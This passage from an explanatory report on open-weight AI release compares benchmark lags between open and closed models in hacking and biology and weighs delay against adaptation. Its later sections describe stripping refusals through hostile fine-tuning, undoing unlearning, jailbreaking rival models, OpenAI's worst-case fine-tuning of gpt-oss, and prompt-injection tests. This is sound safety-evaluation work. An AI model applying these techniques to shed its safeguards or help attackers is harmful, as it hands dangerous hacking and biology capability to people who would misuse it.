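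That level can be very low if the other developer publishes weights, since almost any monitored API is more protective. The clause would be harder to apply if OpenAI wanted to publish weights itself, because it would probably have to rely on filtering the training data to show that its safeguards were stronger.

Apart from this clause, rivals affect OpenAI's decisions in another way. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges whether safeguards are sufficient, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds.

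### Three ways to limit the total

One solution is to fix the date of the baseline. OpenAI does this for biology and chemistry, where a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, uses the same date. In the example of five releases, a fixed baseline of 15 would allow the first release but stop the second, which would bring the total increase to 8.

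A fixed baseline has its own problems. Once someone publishes a model that exceeds the limit, every later model of equal ability also fails, even though withholding it may prevent very little harm. The comparison also becomes harder to run as the baseline gets older. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers can't recreate the tools of 2021 just by giving people a web browser.

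Another fix is to cap absolute risk. If the cap were 25 successful attacks a year, the first two releases would bring the total to 23 and the third would exceed the cap. This limits the harm people care about, but it gives the whole allowance to whoever publishes first. It also requires estimating total risk, which is harder than comparing two models.

Developers mostly substitute a capability level for such a cap. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with High capability. Most safeguards no longer hold once weights are published, so in practice this rule should stop OpenAI from publishing the weights of most models at that level. The rule still depends on what harm OpenAI counts, and its two documents set very different thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,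 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

Companies can also report total risk without capping it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months that assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the reports. A report makes a series of small increases in risk harder to overlook, though it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model.

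Another fix is to add up the risk from all the models that developers expect to release in a given period, such as the next year. This would catch both the five releases that together add 20 and the two simultaneous releases that add 10. Developers would have to disclose unreleased models and launch plans to a common assessor, who would need the power to delay some releases. Özcan and colleagues propose a less demanding approach, with shared standards that set stricter conditions for more advanced models. Every developer would face the same test, but nobody would necessarily add up the results.

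The usual objection is that one developer's restraint changes little if others publish similar models. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, people could have downloaded similar models from DeepSeek and Alibaba a few weeks later. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect some countries to remain permissive even if others require safeguards (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). The objection is strong against a policy that binds only one company, but weaker against a rule that covers all the leading developers. Even for one company, it doesn't show that restraint is worthless, because attackers would still get the capability later.

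### Harm brought forward

If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, a release today mostly brings harm forward. If the new model adds 5 successful attacks a year, the release causes about 1.7 additional attacks, because attackers get the capability four months earlier. That is fewer than a critic would get by counting 5 a year indefinitely, but more than the zero a developer might count because a rival is coming.

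This calculation assumes that an attack does the same damage whenever it happens. If defenders are improving their systems in the meantime, an attack in March may succeed where the same attack in July would fail. In that case, a release that moves the capability from July to March causes harm that would not have happened otherwise.

Others will probably catch up as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite a finding by Pilz, Heim and Brown that better algorithms and hardware had been reducing the cost of training a model to a given level of performance for a decade. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered to train a model of the same quality for about a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years, and far more organisations could afford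 it. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3.

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping a particular capability away from terrorists is much harder, she argues, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

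Toner accepts that AI models could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks trying to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely would be ineffective and a threat to freedom. Toner would rather delay the spread a little and use the time well.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls that time an "adaptation buffer," the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it. During the buffer, operators of power grids and water systems could strengthen their security, and software companies could build the newest models' abilities into their defensive tools. Governments could improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment, and tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders. Toner offers these as illustrations and claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

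The buffer can be longer than the related open-closed lag, because it begins as soon as people can clearly forecast a capability rather than when a closed model reaches it. Defenders can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting better, as well as by delaying wide access. Toner argued in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to doing so.

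A more recent case is Astra, which OpenAI rated in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If open-weight models trail by four months, the average lag Epoch AI found, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in early 2027. That date is very rough because the lag in hacking skill may differ from the lag in overall capability, but it gives defenders a reason to act now.

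Bernardi and colleagues explain more precisely what adapting involves by following a harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use succeeds, and damage follows. For example, criminals might use a model to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal its documents. Restrictions on open weights act on the spread, while adaptation acts on the last three stages.

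- The company can make the attempt harder by keeping names and contact details off the internet. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance.
- It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open sensitive files, so that fewer attempts succeed. This is defence.
- It can put false documents on its servers, so that a successful theft is worth less. This is remedy.

In the formula for marginal risk, avoidance and defence lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and remedy lowers its severity. All three measures also work against criminals who use an older model or no AI. A country that adapts well therefore reduces its absolute risk, regardless of which developer publishes a model next.

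### How much a few months buy

The value of a delay depends on how quickly defences improve. Suppose, again with invented rates, that defenders get early access to a model that finds a certain kind of software flaw, and that they halve the share of unpatched systems every three months. After t months, the share still unpatched is (1/2)^(t/3). If they need two years to halve it, the share is (1/2)^(t/24).

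| Delay before attackers get the model | Still unpatched if the share halves every 3 months | Still unpatched if it halves every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Two weeks | 90% | 99% |
| Four months | 40% | 89% |
| Ten months | 10% | 75% |

With fast patching, a four-month delay leaves attackers only 40% of the original targets, and a ten-month delay leaves 10%. If the damage in any month is proportional to the number of unpatched systems, the four-month delay prevents 60% of the total damage rather than just postponing it. A two-week delay, like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, prevents much less damage, even with fast patching.

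The table assumes that attackers have no other way to get the capability. If one developer waits ten months but a rival publishes after four, attackers get a comparable model while 40% of systems are unpatched, so the last six months of the wait achieve almost nothing. Developers who wait together can therefore gain much more than a developer who waits alone.

The case for delay also assumes that defenders use the time. A developer that withholds a finished model from everyone gives defenders very little to work with. The staged release that Thinking Machines Lab favours would therefore start with defenders, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. But each later stage gives access to more people who might misuse the model, and Thinking Machines Lab admits it doesn't yet know how to measure whether society is ready for a release.

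### When a delay is worth little

A short delay helps little where defences improve slowly, as the last column of the table shows. Factories and hospitals often keep equipment for many years, and some of it is difficult to update. Defences against biological attacks can also take years to build. Four months would be enough to tighten some DNA screening rules, but probably not to develop a new vaccine and build the factories to make it. A longer delay could still be valuable in these cases. When an attack might kill many thousands of people, even an 11% reduction in risk matters a lot.

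According to Bengio and colleagues, there is also little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of most measures for making society more resilient to AI. Spending has been small too. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems totalled up to £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has since pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience, which could change this considerably. But the benefits of better defences are spread across everyone, so any one company or agency has a weak incentive to pay for them.

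A delay also achieves little if attackers can already get the same help from a closed model whose safeguards they know how to defeat. A buffer can end early if, as Toner points out, someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Progress could also be so fast that several new threats arrive together, in which case Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances."

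Kapoor and colleagues found no easy defence against fake sexual images of real people, so most of the harm would probably still occur after a delay. But the delay would spare the people whom users would have targeted in the meantime.

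## Benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

The estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models and score in the same way. Other benchmark estimates range from two to ten months. They differ partly because the gap itself varies by skill, and partly because researchers make different choices about which tasks to use, which models to count and which dates to compare.

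### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same tasks and count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier.

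Benchmarks can only compare an open model with a closed one if both have been run on the same tests. Often they haven't, because tests quickly become too easy. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), evaluations meant to stay hard for years are "saturated in months." Once the leading models all score near the top, a test can't distinguish between them, and researchers move on to a harder one that the older models were never run on.

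Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, gets around this. A student who scores 60% on a hard paper may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy paper. If enough other students sat both papers, a statistician can work out how much harder the first one was and put everyone on the same scale. For AI models, each model gets a number for its ability, θ, and each task gets a number for its difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

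probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The method sets all the abilities and difficulties so that the predicted results fit the real ones as closely as possible. This version of the method comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. On its scale, as in chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model rated 400 points above a task's difficulty should solve it about 91% of the time, and one rated 400 points below about 9%.

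CAISI uses 15 benchmarks and 35 models to fit one scale for general capability, and it fits a separate scale for hacking. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index. Any such scale reduces everything a model can do to one number, so a model with one great strength and one great weakness looks average.

Once the models are on a common scale, the lag can be calculated from their release dates. Suppose an open-weight model released in June scores 1,200, and the best closed models scored 1,150 in December and 1,220 in February. The February model was the first to reach the open model's level, so the lag is four months.

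This kind of lag measures how long ago closed models had the capabilities that people can now download, but it doesn't predict when people will be able to download today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag can't be used to predict how long open models will take to reach that score.

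### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It first published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI ran two kinds of test on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the open-weight model best at hacking at the time.

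One AISI test used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could do 18 of them, while the hardest eight usually required a person with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran a larger set of 96 tasks that allowed about four times as much text per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

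The other test, "The Last Ones," simulated an attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines, and an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released.

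AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the network attack. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The result is also hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, and the data don't show whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

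In earlier tests, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Those tests were internal, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the newer ones. If the two sets of tests are comparable, the lag in hacking shrank by about a third within a year.

AISI also compared costs using developers' advertised prices. Its per-task figures include only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

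| Open model and its closed match | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed | Full-length network attack, open | Full-length network attack, closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 | $46 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 | $1.19 | $85 |

For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but much less on the network attack, where it tended to get stuck early. Real costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, and someone using their own hardware would pay for the machines instead.

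### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month with different tasks and got nearly the same result for hacking. It placed the model level with Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. It placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general capability, which implies a lag of about six months.

The separate scores show how much those summaries depend on the choice of test.

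| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software faults | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
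| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but about half as high as GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview on PortBench. Both results come from the same laboratory, and reporting only one could make the lag look trivial or very large.

CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, unlike the other four tests. Questions and answers from public tests easily end up in the web text that models learn from, a problem called contamination that a private test avoids. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination could explain the difference, but so could PortBench's longer tasks, which involve rewriting a whole program rather than fixing one fault. Either way, estimates based on public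 tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. They found that K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models.

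The first test, ExploitBench, measures how well models can write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, a model earns credit for every stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

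K3 never reached the last stage, which gives an attacker control of the target. The leading closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The overall scores understate this difference, because an exploit that runs the attacker's code can start a break-in, which is more serious than crashing a browser.

On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading closed models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had done so before April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

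Measured by when each model first completed the attack, K3 was only about three months behind. Ten attempts are too few to show that a model with one success is worse than a model with two or three. By July, however, the two best closed models completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. An attacker who can keep trying at low cost may care mostly about the first success, but one who gets a single chance before the victim notices needs a model that succeeds reliably.

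Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the multi-stage attacks in one of Irregular's test suites, a few months after closed models first did. In another suite, where models must find new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success. Irregular thinks that K3 mostly has the hacking knowledge it needs, and that the best closed models are better at staying on course through a long operation.

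The Decoder, a news site, suggests a reason why K3 might be further behind in hacking than in other skills. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Anthropic's filters block answers to advanced hacking requests, so a developer who distilled Claude would get few good exploits to train on, even while collecting plenty of other good code. The scores fit this explanation, but they don't show that Moonshot distilled Claude.

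The institutes called the assessment preliminary, with good reason. They placed K3 on CAISI's hacking scale using only ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all concern a single piece of software. GLM-5.2's score of 24% differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small differences between models on this test don't mean much, but the gap between 32% and 76% is far too large to dismiss this way.

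### Later estimates for hacking

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. The estimate uses a hacking index that Epoch AI first built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. GLM-5.3 scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 roughly matched the closed frontier of early spring. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

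In the newest comparison, from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the easiest network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5.

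Neither model got through the hardest network, Zero Energy. Its designers did not deliberately build in a way to break into it, and security professionals had reviewed its defences, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The best open-weight model can therefore match the best closed models of June and still fail completely at a task that the best closed model of December completes every time.

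### General capability and biology

Estimates of the lag in general capability are mostly a little shorter. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, gives an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's more recent figures show Kimi K3.1 Pro as the highest-scoring open-weight model on 3 December 2026, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. They also put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December.

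Raschka's figures for earlier models don't show a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. The lag also varies by skill. In a test that asked models to reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

None of these studies estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biological questions, but not whether its answers were correct. AISI has tested models on biology for years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But the report doesn't separate the biology results of open and closed models. AISI also warns against applying its estimate of the lag in hacking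 to other capabilities.

GLM-5.2 nearly ties the closed models on GPQA, a multiple-choice exam that includes biology. This is weak evidence of a short lag, because all the leading models score above 90% and the exam can no longer show much difference between them. GPQA also has little to do with fixing an experiment that has gone wrong, which is one of the things an untrained person would most need help with. So it is unclear whether open-weight models are two months behind, a year behind, or level with closed models on the misuse that could kill the most people.

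### Why the figures differ

| Source | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
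| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

The first five rows estimate how far GLM-5.2 is behind the frontier, and they range from 3.4 months to nearly seven, mostly because the tasks differ. GLM-5.2 is closest to the frontier on short, self-contained problems and furthest behind on long ones. Epoch AI and CAISI disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in general capability, though they tested different models on different benchmarks.

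Epoch AI also seems to have counted back from October, when it did the analysis, while AISI counted from each open model's release date. Counting from the date of analysis can easily add a month to the lag. In Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December only because 29 days had passed.

The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka includes only models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI's December comparison uses Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts access to. Including restricted models can lengthen the lag but not shorten it, because the date when a closed model first reached a given score can only become earlier.

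Closed models also improve in jumps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with February's closed models when AISI tested it. As AISI noted at the time, the model's short lag therefore did not show how long open-weight models would take to match the April jump. Epoch AI's October estimate of a longer lag may partly reflect the extra time that open-weight developers needed.

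Finally, the scores are uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6 a general score of about 152, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158. Both fall inside K2.6's range, although they were released eight months apart. The range somewhat overstates the uncertainty in these comparisons, because errors in the scale probably push all the models' scores in the same direction. Still, a one-month difference between two estimates shouldn't carry much weight.

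### What the tests leave out

Evaluators probably don't get the best performance out of open-weight models. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The software around a model, which lets it use tools and keep track of its work, can matter much more. AISI found that in late 2024 the best such software raised success rates on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation greatly understates the risk, though the consultancy sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in the subject. An attacker who spends weeks building tools around an open-weight model could be closer to the frontier than any of these lags implies. But closed models also improve with better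 tools, so it is hard to say how much the lag would change.

CAISI and AISI switched off the filters around the closed models they tested. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, because a blocked request would otherwise look like a lack of skill. But the public doesn't have access to the unfiltered versions. If the filters work, the closed model available to an ordinary attacker is worse at hacking than the one tested, and an open-weight model could outperform it despite a measured lag of several months.

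The simulated networks are also easier than many real ones. In "The Last Ones," nobody watches for intruders, alarms have no consequences, and the designers built in a route to the goal. AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one complete attack only that the model can break into small, weakly defended systems when someone gives it initial access. AISI's newer networks have better security but still no human defenders. The lack of defenders makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. It could also make the lag look longer or shorter than it is, depending on which models are better at staying hidden.

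### Why a lag is not marginal risk

Marginal risk depends on what attackers could do without the release, so an open model's lag behind the closed frontier is often the wrong comparison.

On AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Mythos 5, but that gap doesn't measure how much risk its release added. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, so the baseline for most attackers was a different model, perhaps the original Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, or a public closed model whose filters they could get around. If K3.1 Pro is much better than all of these, its release could add a lot of risk, however far it trails Mythos 5.

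Even an open-weight model with no lag behind closed models adds little risk as long as attackers can get the same help from a closed model whose safeguards don't work.

The gap in months also doesn't measure harm, because one month's progress might improve a model's spelling and another's might take it from crashing a browser to controlling one. Kimi K3 was a few months behind the frontier when it failed at all 41 attempts to reach full control. For an attacker who needs full control, those months are the difference between a useful tool and a useless one. But an attacker who only needs to break into badly defended systems may gain nothing from using the newest model over an older one.

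Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI found in December that the lag in hacking had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of open-weight models had risen. If open-weight models stay five months behind, they improve as fast as closed models did five months earlier. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach capabilities like those of today's closed frontier models in 2027.

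The benchmark comparison that comes closest to measuring marginal risk is usually between a new open-weight model and the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on exploit building, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with step 11. These differences got much less attention than the gap between K3 and the American models. A better test would also include the closed models available to the public, with their filters on, and give every model the same budget and tools. It would still measure only what the models do by themselves, without the skills and contacts most attackers have or the mistakes they make.

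## Experiments on open models with their safeguards removed

Most benchmark comparisons test an open-weight model as its developer published it. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals still active. An attacker can remove those refusals or otherwise modify the model, so the risk of a release depends on how dangerous other people can make the model. A developer can estimate this by attacking its own model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025 and Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling in 2026.

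### Why refusal rates reveal little

Developers often report how many harmful requests a model refuses. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a business that wants to build a product on Beam, but they don't show how the model would respond after someone retrained it.

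Refusals are easy to remove, and other safety training is not much harder to undo. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have undone "unlearning," which is training meant to make a model forget a subject. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights. Researchers who design sturdier methods often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But when other teams attack these models, the best defences last only several hundred steps. The methods that last longer tend to make a model less knowledgeable and less fluent in general.

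People can also weaken refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can do this, so a hospital that trains a model on its own notes could unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous questions.

Users are more likely to keep safety training that protects them. CAISI tried publicly known ways of hijacking GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. People who use GLM-5.2 as an assistant have no reason to remove that protection, unlike the refusals, which someone who wants help with an attack has reason to remove.

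### How OpenAI attacked its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, assumes an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's role and used the company's best training methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They kept the altered versions private.

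The experiments relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same.

The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They taught the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on public datasets and on material that OpenAI had developed with specialists. In early tests, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers gave it extra training on that task.

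The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text. It could use a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions. They did not specifically train gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a High level and unlikely to gain much from such training.

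The researchers did not fine-tune the three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. When these models refused a question, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. OpenAI's own o3 represented closed models.

The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals as a baseline. This was meant to approximate what an attacker could get by defeating o3's safeguards, or by splitting a harmful question into parts that look harmless. Because this is the highest baseline o3 can provide, the comparison tends to understate what the release adds for people who can't get past a closed model's safeguards. The comparison with open-weight models doesn't have this problem.

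### Results in biology

| Test | What the model has to do | Human experts' score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Beat the experts; no clear difference from the three open rivals |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
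| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in procedures that are not online | Based on 12 biologists with PhDs | Below the experts and o3; clearly above the three open rivals |

The experts' scores were calculated in different ways. The 54% on ProtocolQA is the score at the 80th percentile of experts, while the 80% on Tacit Knowledge is the score for the experts' most common answer to each question.

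gpt-oss did best on questions that a knowledgeable writer could answer, and worst at working out why an experiment had failed. Before the extra training, it scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. A test of the published version alone would have missed knowledge that was already in the weights.

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Biologists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each. Because the procedures can't be found online, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which probably makes this the most trustworthy of the four tests. gpt-oss also had its clearest lead over other open-weight models on this test, even before the extra training.

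SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

The researchers had the model answer the same multiple-choice questions many times and took its most frequent answer, but the scores didn't improve. gpt-oss also can't process images, which would limit its usefulness in a laboratory. Someone troubleshooting a failed experiment would have to describe it in writing instead of showing the model a photograph.

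### Results in hacking

Further training in hacking improved gpt-oss's score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. In tests on five small simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused a hacking task in these tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to search the web 74% of the time, and a search turned up something useful only 4% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

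An attacker could also let the model keep trying until it succeeds. The researchers estimated from observed success rates that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set at least once. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own computers might be able to run that many attempts, but hundreds of failures inside a company's network would carry a high risk of discovery for someone trying to stay hidden.

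These results are already dated, because newer models are much better at the long tasks that gpt-oss kept failing. For example, Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack less than a year after gpt-oss came out. The two studies used different simulated networks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the finding that further training barely helped gpt-oss can't be applied to a model that already completes such attacks.

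### How much the gpt-oss study settles

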